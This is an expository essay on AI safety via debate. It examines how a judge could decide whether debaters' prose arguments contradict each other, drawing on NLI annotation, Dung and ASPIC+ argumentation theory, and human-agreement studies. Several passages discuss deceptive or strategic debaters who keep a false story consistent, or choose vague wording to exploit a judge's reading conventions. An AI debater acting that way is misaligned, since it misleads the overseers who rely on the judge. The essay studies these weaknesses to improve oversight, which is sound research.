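# Deciding whether natural-language arguments contradict each other in language-model debate

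## What counts as an attack and what counts as a contradiction

AI debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. Each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's. This reward is meant to favour the truth, but it also rewards any objection that shakes the judge's confidence in the opponent, even an irrelevant one. This has led to interest in designs that count an objection only if it logically conflicts with something the opponent has argued. True statements never conflict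 with one another, so if two arguments contradict each other, at least one contains something false.

The case for debate already depends partly on finding contradictions. Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives a possible reason: a deceptive debater has to keep a false story consistent, while the opponent only has to expose a flaw in it. OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which shares its title with Irving and colleagues' paper, gives an example from a game about a hidden photograph. A liar who claims that a cat's green eye is a blade of grass must then explain why there is no green above or below it. A weak judge may also find it easier to decide whether two statements conflict than to decide who argued well. In experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, *Humans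 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that in most settings weaker model judges did not gain from debate to a degree comparable with human judges, and in some settings debate lowered their accuracy.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) has no rule about conflict between statements. It suggests telling the judge something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In its running example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A human judge can easily follow this exchange, but it is harder to say which of the statements contradict each other, and the answer depends first on what "contradict" means.

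### Arguments, support and attack

An argument gives one or more reasons, called premises, for a claim, called the conclusion, that is open to doubt. An inference leads from the premises to the conclusion. In Alice's objection, the premise is that the passport won't arrive in time, and the conclusion is that Bali is ruled out. One argument supports another by counting in its favour and attacks another by counting against it.

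An attack need not rule anything out. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2024), in *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, take three statements from an online debate collection. The first is "Abortion should be legal". The statement that a baby should not come into the world unwanted supports it, and the statement that abortion raises the risk of breast cancer attacks it. Leave aside whether the medical claim is true. Someone could accept it and still think abortion should be legal, just as most people who accept that tobacco causes cancer think tobacco should be legal. The attack puts a consideration on the other side of the scale, and both statements could be true. (Some formal argumentation frameworks take attacks as given, while others derive them from conflicts in content.)

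### Strict and loose contradiction

Aristotle held that the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of the same subject, at the same time and in the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) distinguishes two ways statements can conflict under this principle. If two statements are contradictories, such as "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting", exactly one is true. Contraries, such as "The dog is black all over" and "The dog is white all over", cannot both be true, but both are false if the dog is brown.

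"Alaska is the best destination" and "Bali is the best destination" are contraries. Refuting the claim about Bali doesn't support the claim about Alaska, because Hawaii may be better than both. A judge who mistakes contraries for contradictories will wrongly count one debater's failure as support for the other's claim. Irving and colleagues recognize a similar problem. In their game, if Alice starts with Alaska and responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose however good Hawaii is, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They accept that result because they are interested in fully trained debaters, who would have opened with the best answer.

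Contraries are enough for catching falsehoods, because at least one of the two must be false. Researchers who build systems to find contradictions in text mostly use a weaker standard. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) first gives the strict logical standard, on which two sentences contradict if there is no possible world in which both are true. It then adopts a looser one instead, on which they contradict if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously".

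They did this because they wanted a tool that would flag discrepancies between descriptions of the same event, for instance in news or intelligence reports, and such a tool had to match what readers take to be incompatible. Most readers see a conflict between "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally", although the two are logically consistent because each could have sold a boat to the other.

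Under the looser standard, De Marneffe and colleagues also assume that compatible phrases refer to the same person or thing unless something clearly indicates otherwise. In one example, the first sentence says that a woman stabbed her partner because she didn't want to watch a football match, and the second says that a woman passionately wanted to watch it. They count this as a contradiction, although nothing in the text establishes that she is the same woman. They also count conflicts inside reported speech, even though both sentences may accurately report their sources. For example, eyewitnesses said that a man had jumped over the turnstile at a London station, while leaked documents suggested that he walked in casually.

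All of this is sensible for an analyst comparing sources, but in a debate it sacrifices part of contradiction's original appeal. If Sally and John did trade boats, an honest debater who mentions both sales would count as contradicting themselves, even though both statements are true. The looser definition is still the conventional one. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) adopts it. In the paper's opening example, "Cassie hates coffee" seems to contradict the statement that she buys coffee every day, but both can be true if her daily chore is fetching coffee for her colleagues.

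### Two sets of labels that do not line up

Most of the evidence on how well people and machines make these decisions comes from two research tasks. One is natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Researchers call the first text the premise and the second the hypothesis, but "premise" here means only the text that comes first, not a reason for the second. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) define the labels by whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis is necessarily true or appropriate (entailment), necessarily false or inappropriate (contradiction), or neither (neutral).

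The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses worked to a looser standard than "necessarily" suggests. Their instructions asked for a sentence "definitely incorrect about the situation or event", judged partly from what they knew about the world. An older collection, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), contains an extreme example. Workers wrote alternative captions for photographs, and all five annotators labelled "A man is driving down a lonely road" a contradiction of "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people". Both sentences could be true of different scenes, so they conflict only if they describe the same photograph.

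The other task is argument relation classification, in which an annotator or a program labels a pair of texts as support, attack or neither. Carstens and Toni (2015) made an early case for it in *Towards relation based Argumentation Mining*, arguing that a sentence can be plainly factual by itself and still carry argumentative meaning in context. Some researchers, including Gorur and colleagues, drop the "neither" label and make annotators or models choose between support and attack.

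The pairs in this table are invented, and each carries both kinds of label.

| First text | Second text | NLI label | Argument relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two piers of the old bridge have cracked. | The old bridge has some damage. | entailment | support |
| Two piers of the old bridge have cracked. | The town should close the old bridge to cars. | neutral | support |
| Closing the old bridge to cars would lengthen ambulance trips. | The town should close the old bridge to cars. | neutral | attack |
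| The old bridge has green railings. | The town should close the old bridge to cars. | neutral | neither |
| The old bridge is in perfect condition. | Two piers of the old bridge have cracked. | contradiction | attack |
| The old bridge, which opened in 1931, is unsafe and should close. | The old bridge, which opened in 1934, should close. | contradiction | support |

"Neutral" appears beside all three argument relations. An NLI annotator decides whether two texts can both be true, and a reason for or against a policy is usually compatible with the policy being right. The last row shows the opposite mismatch, where the texts disagree about a date but one gives a reason to accept the other's conclusion. Annotation studies have measured how often attack and contradiction coincide in real arguments, but the definitions alone show that neither label can substitute for the other.

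Under a rule that admits only contradictions, the ambulance objection fails as worded. Its author can get it admitted by rewording it as "The town should not close the old bridge to cars, because closing it would lengthen ambulance trips", which directly contradicts the opposing conclusion but makes the same claim about ambulances. The judge can also admit the original wording by reading an unstated premise into the case for closure, such as that closing the bridge would harm nobody, and finding that the objection contradicts it. The judge then decides whether the other side ever relied on that premise.

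### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Accuracy, the share of pairs a contradiction detector labels correctly, is a misleading score when contradictions are scarce. *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) reports that they made up only about 10% of the cases in a public test of entailment systems. A program that always answered "no" when asked whether a pair was a contradiction would have been right about 90% of the time.

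Researchers therefore report two other numbers. Precision is the share of the pairs flagged as contradictions that really are contradictions. Recall is the share of the real contradictions that the system flags. F1 combines them in a way that punishes a low value of either:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best version of the system that de Marneffe and colleagues built in 2008 had a precision of about 62% and a recall of about 32% on one development set, for an F1 of 0.42. If a debate used such a detector, low precision would lead to penalties for conflicts that aren't there, and low recall would leave real ones unpenalized. For tasks with several labels, researchers often use macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, in which a good score on support can hide a poor one on attack.

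All these scores need a set of correct answers, and in practice the correct answer is whatever label most of the human annotators chose. So it matters how well annotators agree, and raw agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

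Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, label 100 pairs. Ann calls 20 of them contradictions and Ben calls 15, including 10 that Ann also flagged. That leaves 10 pairs that only Ann flags, 5 that only Ben flags, and 75 that neither does. They agree on 10 + 75 = 85 pairs, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.85. By chance, both would say "contradiction" in 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of cases and "no contradiction" in 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.71. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which means that their agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect.

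*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) cites a kappa of 0.7 as the commonly accepted threshold for reliable labels, and reports 0.723 for a collection of more than 25,000 sentences on topics such as gun control and nuclear energy. For the photograph captions, Bowman and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for larger groups of annotators, and obtained 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. Annotators agreed most on contradiction, but crowdworkers had written those pairs to be contradictory, and each pair was about a single scene.

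### What the texts leave open

A high kappa is evidence that annotators share a way of reading, but they can share one even when the text doesn't determine whether two sentences contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking and neutral if they don't, and the text doesn't make clear which is the case. There is no good general policy for such pairs. Annotators who never assume a shared event will find contradictions only between broad universal claims, while those who always assume one must find a contradiction even between a report of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court and a remark about what the speaker ate for lunch.

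Bowman and colleagues largely avoided the problem by tying both sentences to the same photograph. De Marneffe and colleagues presumed that matching phrases refer to the same thing. Both groups chose a convention before labelling began, so their labels depend on that convention as well as on the text.

Debaters are not describing a shared photograph, and they have a stake in the ruling when they choose their words. Suppose Alice says the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob says expedited service takes two weeks. They contradict each other if the trip is next month, but both are right if it is next week. Neither gives a date, so the judge has to supply one or decline to rule. A ruling that two arguments contradict each other can therefore depend on what the judge assumes as well as on what is in the texts.

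## How argumentation theory derives attacks from contradictions

The best-known formal theory of argument, from Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, models a dispute as a graph in which each node is an argument and each arrow is an attack. The arguments have no internal structure, so the theory doesn't represent contradictions between them and can't explain why one attacks another. It takes the attacks as given and defines which arguments a reasonable person could accept. Later frameworks, including ASPIC+, represent the premises and inferences inside each argument and derive the attacks from conflicts between them. But someone still has to specify which statements conflict, which is the hard part when the arguments are in ordinary prose.

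### Dung's graphs

Dung's central idea is defence. A set of arguments S defends an argument A if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. If nothing attacks A, every set defends it. Write F(S) for all the arguments that S defends:

$$F(S) = \{A : \text{for every } B \text{ that attacks } A, \text{ some } C \in S \text{ attacks } B\}$$

The grounded extension is the most cautious set of acceptable arguments. In a finite graph, one can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until the set stops changing. The first application adds the arguments that nothing attacks, and each later one adds the arguments that the current set defends.

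In Dung's own example, a man and a woman whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. He says that their governments can't negotiate because hers doesn't recognize his (call this argument $i_1$). She replies that his government doesn't recognize hers either ($a$). He answers that her government is a terrorist government ($i_2$). Dung draws arrows in both directions between $i_1$ and $a$, and one arrow from $i_2$ to $a$. The computation then runs:

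$$F(\emptyset) = \{i_2\}, \qquad F(\{i_2\}) = \{i_1, i_2\}, \qquad F(\{i_1, i_2\}) = \{i_1, i_2\}$$

The man wins because $i_2$ disposes of the only attack on $i_1$.

None of these arrows marks a contradiction between the statements. Each government could refuse to recognize the other, and hers could be a terrorist government as well. Dung derives the arrows from the commonsense rule that whoever causes a state of affairs is responsible for it unless the action was justified. By that rule, her reply implies that his government is responsible too, and he answers with a justification that stops the rule from applying. Someone who thought two governments can share the blame might draw no arrow between $i_1$ and $a$.

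When a graph contains only two arguments and they attack each other, the grounded extension is empty. In Dung's example, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other concludes that he isn't, because he is a Republican. Both arguments are attacked, so F(∅) = ∅ and the computation stops immediately. Dung also defines a less cautious standard, the preferred extension, a largest possible set of arguments that don't attack one another and that together defend every member. The Nixon graph has two of these, one for each argument. The calculations below use the grounded extension because it better models a judge who shouldn't take sides without a reason.

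Whoever draws one of Dung's graphs stipulates its attacks, which are the arrows between arguments. A debater who could draw the graph would add an arrow from their own argument to every rival and leave out the arrows coming back. Modgil and Prakken, in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, point out that Dung's framework is too abstract to give any guidance on choosing the attacks. They developed ASPIC+ partly to supply that guidance.

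### Three kinds of attack in ASPIC+

Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, describe ASPIC+ as a framework for specifying argumentation systems. Its user has to supply:

- a formal language for writing statements;
- a contrariness function, which lists for each statement the statements that conflict with it;
- strict rules, which always lead from true premises to a true conclusion, and defeasible rules, which give a good but not decisive reason to accept one;
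- a name for each defeasible rule that others may challenge, which works as a statement that the rule applies;
- a stock of premises, divided into axioms, which nobody may attack, and ordinary premises, which anyone may.

A premise by itself counts as an argument. Applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments makes a larger argument that contains those arguments as subarguments. One argument attacks another if its conclusion conflicts with any of three kinds of vulnerable point in the other.

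| Attack | The attacker's conclusion conflicts with |
|---|---|
| Undermining | an ordinary premise |
| Rebutting | the conclusion of a defeasible rule |
| Undercutting | the statement that a defeasible rule applies |

Modgil and Prakken illustrate all three with one example. Suppose we believe that a man called John was in Holland Park one morning, and infer that he was in London. This inference is strict, because Holland Park is in London. Then Jan tells us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Jan's testimony undermines our argument by attacking its premise. If we add that we saw John in the park while jogging, "John was in Holland Park" becomes a conclusion drawn from what we saw, and the testimony now rebuts it. Then we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend. This gives Jan a reason to lie, which undercuts the inference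 from "Jan says he met John in Amsterdam" to "John was in Amsterdam".

The undercut removes only our justification for inferring from Jan's statement that John was in Amsterdam. It doesn't deny the conclusion. Jan certainly said that John was there, and he could be right even though he has a reason to lie. The answer about the terrorist government in Dung's example works the same way.

Nobody can rebut or undercut a strict step, because its premises guarantee its conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. One could therefore try to avoid undercuts by making every inference strict and adding a premise such as "witnesses normally tell the truth", which opponents could then undermine. This would suit a debate rule that admits only contradictions, because every objection would deny a premise. But Modgil and Prakken report an objection to treating generalizations as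 strict. Strict inferences also allow reasoning from the denial of the conclusion to the denial of a premise, so "a man usually has no beard" would imply that someone with a beard is usually not a man.

ASPIC+ also derives undercuts from a conflict, but the conflict is with the claim that a rule applies. Debaters rarely state that claim, so a judge limited to contradictions can recognize an undercut only by treating "and this inference is a good one here" as part of what the opponent said.

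### Where the conflicts come from

The contrariness function can list a conflict in one direction or in both. If statement q is on p's list and p is not on q's, then q is a contrary of p. If each is on the other's list, they are contradictories. These terms don't have their traditional meanings here. The statements about the black dog and the white dog are contraries in the traditional sense, but a user of ASPIC+ would normally enter them as contradictories, because each counts against the other.

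One-way conflict is useful for assumptions that people make for lack of evidence. If I assume that a train is on time because I've heard of no delay, an announcement of a delay defeats my assumption, but my assumption is no evidence against the announcement. Modgil and Prakken give convenience as a second reason for the function. A user can declare "for pragmatic reasons" that two formulas conflict without showing that one implies the negation of the other. Their example is that any two statements of the form "α is less than β" and "β is less than α" are contradictories. That declaration is correct if "less than" has its usual meaning, but it relies on the user knowing that meaning.

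*Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (Diller, Gaggl and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that prepares ASPIC+ theories for automated reasoning by replacing variables with particular objects. The user enters a theory containing rules, premises and a list of each statement's contraries. In one example, the statement b(1) counts against the assumption a(1) only because of that list, since the letters themselves have no meaning.

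Modgil and Prakken show that the framework's accepted conclusions will be consistent if the user supplies consistent axioms, reasonable preferences between arguments, and strict rules that also run in reverse. To illustrate the last condition, they describe someone who wears a ring, and so is presumably married, but is also a party animal, and so is presumably a bachelor. The user adds a strict rule that married people are not bachelors but forgets the reverse rule, that bachelors are not married. If the presumption about party animals ranks above the one about rings, the system accepts both that the person is a bachelor and that the person is not.

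These conditions guarantee consistency only with respect to the conflicts the user has specified. If the user forgets both rules about marriage, the theory still meets every condition, but its conclusions include that the same person is married and a bachelor, because nothing in the input connects the two words. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, note that a contrariness function usually determines the conflicts in graphs that come from structured arguments. So ASPIC+ derives attacks between arguments from conflicts between statements that somebody has declared or built into the rules.

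### Two sentences about a curfew

In this example, a city has introduced a night curfew. Alice argues (A) that the curfew reduced crime, so the city should keep it. Bob argues (B) that crime rose after the curfew, so the city should hire more police officers. The city could do both, so any conflict must come from the premises. Both premises are ordinary and both inferences are defeasible. A′ and B′ are the subarguments of A and B that consist of the premises alone.

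If the user enters Bob's premise as a contrary of Alice's, B′ attacks A′. B′ also attacks A, because A depends on A′. Liao (2026), in *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks*, criticizes Dung's graphs for drawing these two attacks alike, which hides that the conflict starts at the premise and reaches the larger argument only through its structure. Distinguishing the two attacks doesn't change which arguments are accepted. This table gives the accepted arguments for three possible entries in the contrariness function.

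| Relation between the premises | Attacks | Grounded extension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's is a one-way contrary of Alice's | B′ attacks A′ and A | {B′, B} | B in, A out |
| Mutual contradictories, no preferences | B′ attacks A′ and A; A′ attacks B′ and B | ∅ | neither accepted |
| Compatible | none | {A′, A, B′, B} | both in |

In the one-way case, no argument attacks B′ or B, so F(∅) = {B′, B}. Neither B′ nor B attacks B′, so Alice's arguments are undefended and the next round adds nothing. In the mutual case, every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the computation ends as it did in the Nixon example. In the compatible case, there are no attacks, so the first round accepts all four arguments.

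ASPIC+ also lets the user rank arguments by strength, and an undermining or rebutting attack between contradictories fails if the attacker ranks below its target. If the judge finds Alice's premise better supported than Bob's, then in the mutual case the attack from B′ on A′ fails while the attack from A′ on B′ still succeeds, so A is in and B is out. In the one-way case, the ranking changes nothing. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (Yuste-Ginel, 2026) groups one-way conflicts with undercuts as attacks that succeed whatever the preferences. Labelling the conflict one-way therefore also prevents the judge from weighing Alice's evidence against Bob's.

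The same two sentences can thus give a win to Alice, Bob, both or neither, depending on which conflicts we assume between them. Each result is computed correctly, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute those assumptions. A one-way conflict would make sense if Alice had said only that we should assume the curfew worked unless figures show otherwise. If she was reporting her own figures, a mutual conflict would be more natural. Whether the sentences conflict at all depends on what they mean.

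### The argument that contradiction is stipulated

Alice's premise, "The curfew reduced crime", can mean that there was less crime after the curfew began than before, or that there was less than there would have been without the curfew. Bob's premise, "Crime rose after the curfew", most naturally means that crime rose once the curfew began, but it could mean that crime rose once the city lifted it. In that case, Bob's premise is evidence for Alice's.

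Suppose the city recorded 100 crimes a month before the curfew and 110 while it was in force, and would have recorded 130 without it. Alice is right if she means that crime was lower than it would have been without the curfew, but wrong if she means that it was lower than in the months before. Bob is right if he means that crime rose from 100 to 110. Only one of the four combinations of their readings is a contradiction, the one in which Alice means that crime fell after the curfew began and Bob means that it rose over the same period.

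The example suggests a general argument that a contradiction between two pieces of prose is always, in effect, stipulated:

1. Contradiction is a relation between propositions, the things that are true or false.
2. A sentence expresses a proposition only under a reading.
3. A debater can choose wording that has several reasonable readings, some of which contradict the opponent's claim and some of which don't.
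4. So someone has to rule on the reading before anyone can say whether there is a contradiction, and that ruling settles whether there is an attack.

If this is right, deriving attacks from contradictions only moves the stipulation to an earlier stage. Someone stipulates what B means, and the attack on A follows from that meaning instead of being declared directly. A program that translates prose into logic still has to make this stipulation, since it must pick one formula for "reduced" over another.

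A judge who considers every reading still has to make a ruling, because the readings can give different results and the judge must choose one policy for combining them in all cases. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel study disputes in which it is uncertain which premises or rules are available, and they represent each way of settling the uncertainty as a separate graph, called a completion. A judge could extend this idea to uncertain readings by drawing one graph for each combination. In the curfew case, the premises conflict in one graph, and neither argument is accepted there if there are no preferences. Both are accepted in the other three. If the judge requires acceptance in every graph, neither A nor B is accepted, so Bob can defeat Alice's argument with a vague sentence if he doesn't mind losing his own. If acceptance in one graph is enough, both are accepted, and a debater can avoid an objection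 by being vague about the claim being objected to.

### How much the argument proves

The argument doesn't apply to every pair of sentences. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1934" contradict each other on any reasonable reading, provided they are about the same bridge. Two sentences clearly contradict each other if they do so on every combination of their reasonable readings, and they are clearly compatible if they do so on none. The remaining pairs are open, and only these need a ruling that could reasonably have gone the other way. If almost all the disputes that matter were clear, the argument would still be correct, but it would be unimportant.

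But debaters write the sentences, and in a zero-sum game, a debater who is losing on the clear meaning of a claim has a reason to move to an unclear one. Open pairs should therefore be more common between trained opponents than in newspapers or encyclopedias. Someone also has to decide which readings are reasonable, and debaters can contest that too. For example, Bob might say that nobody uses "after the curfew" to mean after its repeal, and Alice might produce a headline that does. How common open pairs are in practice is an empirical question.

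Step 4 also doesn't establish the conclusion, because needing someone to rule doesn't make the ruling arbitrary. Referees rule on whether a ball crossed the line, and they can be wrong. A judge who has to give reasons for a reading is more constrained than one who can simply declare that B attacks A. Suppose the judge reads Alice's "reduced" as a comparison with no curfew because she mentioned rising unemployment. Others can check whether she did. The judge also has to keep to that reading for the rest of the debate. Alice's monthly totals then no longer support her premise, because a fall from one month to the next doesn't show what would have happened without the curfew. She would be equivocating if she used one reading to avoid Bob's objection and the other to fit her evidence.

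I think this is the most important reply, but it has a limit. A judge can use reasons to rule out a strained reading, though not always to choose between two good ones. If Alice mentioned both unemployment and the monthly totals, a judge could write a respectable justification for either reading. Requiring reasons then mainly protects against later inconsistency.

Another protection is to fix how each claim is read before anyone knows which side the reading favours. The debaters could agree on definitions at the start, or a separate reader could restate each claim precisely without seeing the opposing one. Cross-examination, in which a debater answers questions about an earlier claim, can serve a similar purpose if the answers come before it is clear what the dispute is about. The reading would still be stipulated, but the main objection to stipulation is that an interested party might control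 it, and here nobody could have chosen the reading to help one side.

It is hard to know in advance which words to define. Nobody hearing Alice's sentence alone would ask whether "reduced" means a fall over time or a fall relative to what would have happened otherwise, because the difference matters only after someone mentions that crime rose. A reader who restated every claim in advance would have to anticipate every objection to it. Debaters can also exploit fixed conventions. If everyone knows that unqualified causal claims count as comparisons over time, a debater can word a claim so that an opponent's true statement counts as conflicting with it.

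### Charity and harmonious reading

Judges bring habits of interpretation to open pairs, and some well-respected habits favour the verdict "compatible". The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is trying to say something true, well supported and relevant, and look for another meaning when a remark seems false, unsupported or irrelevant. If a friend says "It's raining and it isn't", we suppose they mean there is a light drizzle. W. V. Quine held that when a translation has people asserting obvious absurdities, a mistake in translation is the more likely explanation. Donald Davidson went further and argued that we can't identify what someone believes at all unless we take most of it to be true and consistent. Philosophers call this way of interpreting people the principle of charity.

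A judge who applies charity to both debaters looks for a reading that makes Alice's sentence true and a reading that makes Bob's true. True statements never contradict each other, so if the judge finds both readings, the verdict has to be "compatible". A fully charitable judge will find a contradiction only if every combination of reasonable readings conflicts, and will therefore resolve every open pair as compatible. In the curfew case, three of the four combinations are compatible, but one would have been enough for that verdict.

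Similarly, under the canon of harmonious reading, courts should interpret two legal provisions so that both have effect, if they reasonably can, before concluding that the provisions conflict. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a 1972 law against racial discrimination in federal employment had not repealed the preference that a 1934 law gave Native Americans for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs.

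These habits are justified in their original settings, but the justifications fit debate badly. A court assumes that a legislature wants all of its laws to work together. Alice and Bob have no common purpose, and if they defend answers that can't both be right, the judge knows from the start that at least one of them is defending something false. Quine and Davidson were explaining how anyone comes to understand a speaker, and they allowed that people make mistakes. Neither offered charity as a rule for deciding what a disputed sentence means in an argument between opponents. On Grice's account, the assumption that Bob is saying something true favours a compatible reading, but the assumption that his reply is relevant favours a reading on which he disagrees with Alice.

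De Marneffe and colleagues, by contrast, presume that matching phrases refer to the same thing, which makes a finding of contradiction more likely. A judge with the lawyer's habit and a judge with the analyst's will therefore disagree about open pairs even if both understand every sentence. The choice matters most when a debater is accused of self-contradiction. Charity applies most naturally to the statements of a single speaker, so a charitable judge will try hardest to reconcile them, which helps a liar whose story is becoming inconsistent.

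## Annotation studies of how far people agree that two texts contradict

A contradiction detector's score means little unless a different group of people would give the test examples the same labels. People largely agree on most sentence pairs in the standard NLI collections, but for the rest, asking more people often reveals a stable division of opinion. The division is frequently between "contradiction" and "neutral", which is the distinction a debate judge would have to make.

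### Attacks that are not contradictions

Cabrio and Villata (2014), in *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments*, measured how often attack and contradiction coincide in real arguments. They took debates from Debatepedia and ProCon, two websites that collect arguments for and against propositions. They turned each debate's title into a statement, such as "Coca can be classified as a narcotic", and paired each user's opinion with that statement or with an earlier opinion it answered. An annotator trained in linguistics marked whether each supporting argument also entailed its target and whether each attacking argument also contradicted its target.

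Of the 320 pairs, 180 were supports and 140 were attacks. The annotators counted 100 of the attacks (71.4%) as contradictions and the other 40 as attacks only. A smaller share of the supports, 111 pairs (61.6%), were also entailments.

Cabrio and Villata illustrate an attack without contradiction with two arguments about chewing coca leaves. The first is that the habit is bad for health, with a 1950 United Nations inquiry as evidence. The second is that coca gives people energy for work and helps against fatigue. The first attacks the second, but chewing coca could both harm health and give energy. Under a rule that admits only contradictions, the health argument would fail as worded, like the ambulance objection to closing the old bridge.

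A second annotator independently labelled a sample of 100 pairs, and kappa was 0.74. Cabrio and Villata calculated kappa on the pairs that both annotators had tagged as support or attack, so it measures agreement about contradiction when annotators already agree that one argument counts against the other. The two annotators then discussed their differences and agreed on the published labels.

It is less clear that 71.4% would hold for debates in general. Cabrio and Villata made this collection by extending an earlier one in which every attack was also a contradiction by design. The earlier version had 90 attacks on the 19 topics that both cover. If those pairs kept their labels, only 10 of the 50 attacks added later were contradictions. The overall percentage therefore depends on the mix of old and new pairs, though it would still be representative if the new pairs were the ones left out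 the first time.

Some of the contradictions also depend on how the arguments are interpreted. In the debate about whether coca is a narcotic, one user argues that the leaf must count as a narcotic because cocaine is easy to extract from it, and cites an expert committee's view that an international convention rightly lists it. Another replies that the leaf in its natural state isn't a narcotic and that the convention is absurd. The two arguments contradict each other if both are about how the law should classify coca. If the first user means only that the leaf meets the convention's criteria, and the second means that chewing it doesn't have the effects of a narcotic, both could be right.

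### Asking fifty or a hundred people

With only two annotators, researchers can't tell whether a disagreement is a slip or a common difference in reading. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), took 100 pairs from each of five NLI collections and asked 50 people to judge each pair. The raters assumed that the first sentence was true and used a slider to show how likely the second was, from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

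If people differ only because some are careless, their ratings should scatter around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two models to the ratings of each pair of texts, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and tested both on ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of all pairs, a second curve carried substantial weight, and where the models differed, the one with several curves generally predicted the held-back ratings better. On those pairs, the held-back ratings tended to divide the same way as the others.

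Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for full sentences and 0.56 for a whole paragraph. For example, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about what people do on a particular canal, a larger group moved towards "contradiction" and a smaller one stayed near "neutral". Some of the extra variance could be due to fatigue, since longer texts are more tiring to read. Evidence that the ratings formed a second cluster, which fatigue explains less well, rose between words and sentences but not between sentences and paragraphs.

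The largest collection of this kind is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They gathered 100 new labels for each of 1,514 pairs from SNLI (Bowman and colleagues' photograph captions) and 1,599 from MultiNLI (Williams and colleagues). They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. To keep out careless workers, they set an entry test, which about 40% of candidates failed, and mixed pairs with known answers into the later work.

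The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Nie and colleagues then gave 200 pairs from each source to a separate panel of 100 people. On MultiNLI, the second panel's majority matched the first panel's on 86% of pairs, but matched the original label on only 66%. The two panels chose each label in very similar proportions, though the majority label sometimes changed. Seven open reasoning models that Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* matched the human majority on 61–69% of the MultiNLI pairs.

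One MultiNLI pair shows how this can happen. The first sentence describes some men who went for a drink after work and found a tall, beautiful blonde woman at the bar. The second says that the men didn't appreciate her figure. Of the 100 annotators, 56 chose "contradiction" and 44 chose "neutral". If we draw five people at random from a large population that divides in this way, the probability that at least three choose "contradiction" is

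$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.56^{k}\, 0.44^{5-k} \approx 0.61.$$

A panel of five would therefore label the pair "neutral" about 39% of the time, even if no one made a mistake or changed their mind. A detector that always answered "contradiction" would be marked right or wrong on this pair depending on which five people had labelled it.

These pairs are unusually hard, so the figures don't describe NLI data as a whole. The changed labels amount to about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the full MultiNLI development set. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which the original five annotators had all agreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone chooses the same label and highest when the labels are equally common. Average entropy was 0.31 for the pilot pairs and 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI.

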